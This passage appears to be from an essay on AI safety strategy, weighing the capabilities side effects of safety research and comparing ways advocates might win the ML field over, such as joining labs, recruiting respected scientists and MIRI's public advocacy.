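An outsider who wins respect with a better training method also gives that method to every AI company. Safety researchers call this side effect a capabilities externality. In the post series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argue that safety research should minimize such effects. They want many more ML researchers to work on safety, and a side effect that is tolerable in a small group could be dangerous when thousands of people produce it.

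Ruthenis disagrees in *Reshaping the AI Industry*, partly because the safety field is so small that its contribution to capabilities is a "rounding error" compared with the rest of the industry's. Ruthenis also argues that if a safety method improves products, companies will almost certainly build it into their future models. Ruthenis would count it as a gain if an AI researcher moved to work that helped alignment somewhat and advanced capabilities no faster than their previous work.

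The claim about size was stronger in 2022. Ruthenis assumed 49 researchers on other subjects for each one on safety, but by 2026 the main conferences were accepting only about 11 other papers for each safety paper. A field's size is also a poor measure of what its best members can do. Ruthenis writes elsewhere in the essay that top researchers are orders of magnitude more productive than typical ones, so even a tiny field could produce a result that matters a great deal, which is the aim of the outsider's strategy.

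Ruthenis's comparison with previous work doesn't fit outsiders well either. An ML researcher who takes up alignment may give up some capabilities work, but a philosopher who learns to build faster optimisers in order to be heard gives up philosophy, so anything the philosopher contributes to capabilities is a net addition.

The claim that useful work spreads has more support. RLHF, for example, spread because it was useful. But that benefit comes from the method, which people can use without accepting the argument behind it.

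The harm from a capability result depends largely on how soon someone else would have found it. Suppose an outsider's method halves the computation needed to train a model. If a rival would have published the same idea three months later, companies get the method three months early, and most of the effect then fades. Companies gain much more if nobody else would have found it for five years. Christiano defended RLHF partly by arguing that others would soon have developed it.

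A result earns its author the most credit when hardly anyone else could have produced it, so among results that make AI more powerful, those that earn the most credit tend to do the most harm. Ruthenis suggests strict information security if safety research turns out to speed up capabilities too much, but an outsider can't gain a reputation from a result nobody is allowed to see. A better choice is a result that gives developers little help, such as an attack that exposes a weakness or a proof about safety. Even these have some side effects, since fixing a weakness can make a system more useful.

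In a comment on Ruthenis's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth questions whether safety advocates need to win over the industry. Wentworth thinks a group that could solve the hard parts of alignment would also be far ahead on capabilities, because working out how to align a general intelligence reliably would also teach the group how to build one efficiently. Winning over the industry would only delay the danger, since computing would keep getting cheaper and eventually someone outside the industry could build a dangerous system.

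If Wentworth is right that solving alignment would bring a lead in capabilities, the people who solve it will not need anyone's respect, because they can build the first safe system themselves. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether he is right. RLHF gave OpenAI a better product, which fits his view. MIRI's theorems gave it no visible lead, but MIRI had not solved alignment, so Wentworth would not have expected one.

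Ruthenis replies that the relationship may run only one way. Progress on alignment helps capabilities, but research that ignores alignment may advance capabilities faster, at least until systems are already dangerous. The cost of computing is another problem for Wentworth's claim, because even a small group that understood the problem better than anyone else would still have to persuade a company or a government to supply it.

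### Other ways to spend the same effort

Joining an AI company improves a safety advocate's odds on the first two steps in the chain. In exchange, the company gets the advocate's labour and some control over what the advocate publishes. The dispute over capabilities applies even more strongly here, because most of the company's work is meant to make AI more powerful.

In an October 2026 essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit. People who do so lose access to unreleased models and large computers, but they keep their skills, contacts and record, so they do not become outsiders of Yudkowsky's kind. They can also speak without the company's approval. For someone with such a record, leaving may do more to win acceptance for safety views than publishing another paper. The advice makes joining a company look worse to people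 who have not yet joined, but it doesn't show that they would do better alone.

Advocates could instead try to recruit scientists whom the field already respects. An established scientist has already completed the first two steps of the chain, so a convert has a 30% chance of changing colleagues' views, compared with 1.5% for an outsider. Even if only one approach in ten produced a convert, the overall chance would be 3%, twice the outsider's. Ajeya Cotra's talk at OpenAI may have converted Ilya Sutskever. Converting a scientist can also be much faster than building a reputation, though experts who have already rejected an argument are hard to persuade.

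Ruthenis's essay includes a proposal from Logan Riggs to pay top ML researchers to work on alignment for three months and promise them a vast sum if they solve it. They would almost certainly fail, but might come to appreciate how hard the problem is. Ruthenis thinks something like this is worth trying, but worries that the researchers would solve an easier problem and refuse to admit it. Ruthenis also points out that a new approach to AI could displace the researchers who had been won over, as happened to most leading researchers of the era before machine learning. This is less of a concern if advanced AI is expected soon.

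After years of producing theorems, MIRI turned to urging the public and governments to stop the development of AI more capable than people. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a commentary by someone outside MIRI, says MIRI's leaders put the chance of catastrophe above 90% and do not expect the campaign to succeed, but think every other plan has even worse odds. Advocacy adds nothing to AI capabilities and doesn't depend on conference reviewers. It could also work quickly if an alarming incident changed public opinion.

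The main worry in the commentary is that safety advocates will cancel each other out. MIRI says alignment is nearly hopeless on the present course, while other researchers with long records in the field say hard work might solve it. Politicians who hear both may conclude that nobody understands the problem. A commenter replies that people can disagree about the odds and still want the same laws. According to thezvi, for instance, Christiano has long been more optimistic than MIRI, but he too now wants a pause in work on more powerful algorithms until security and alignment catch up.
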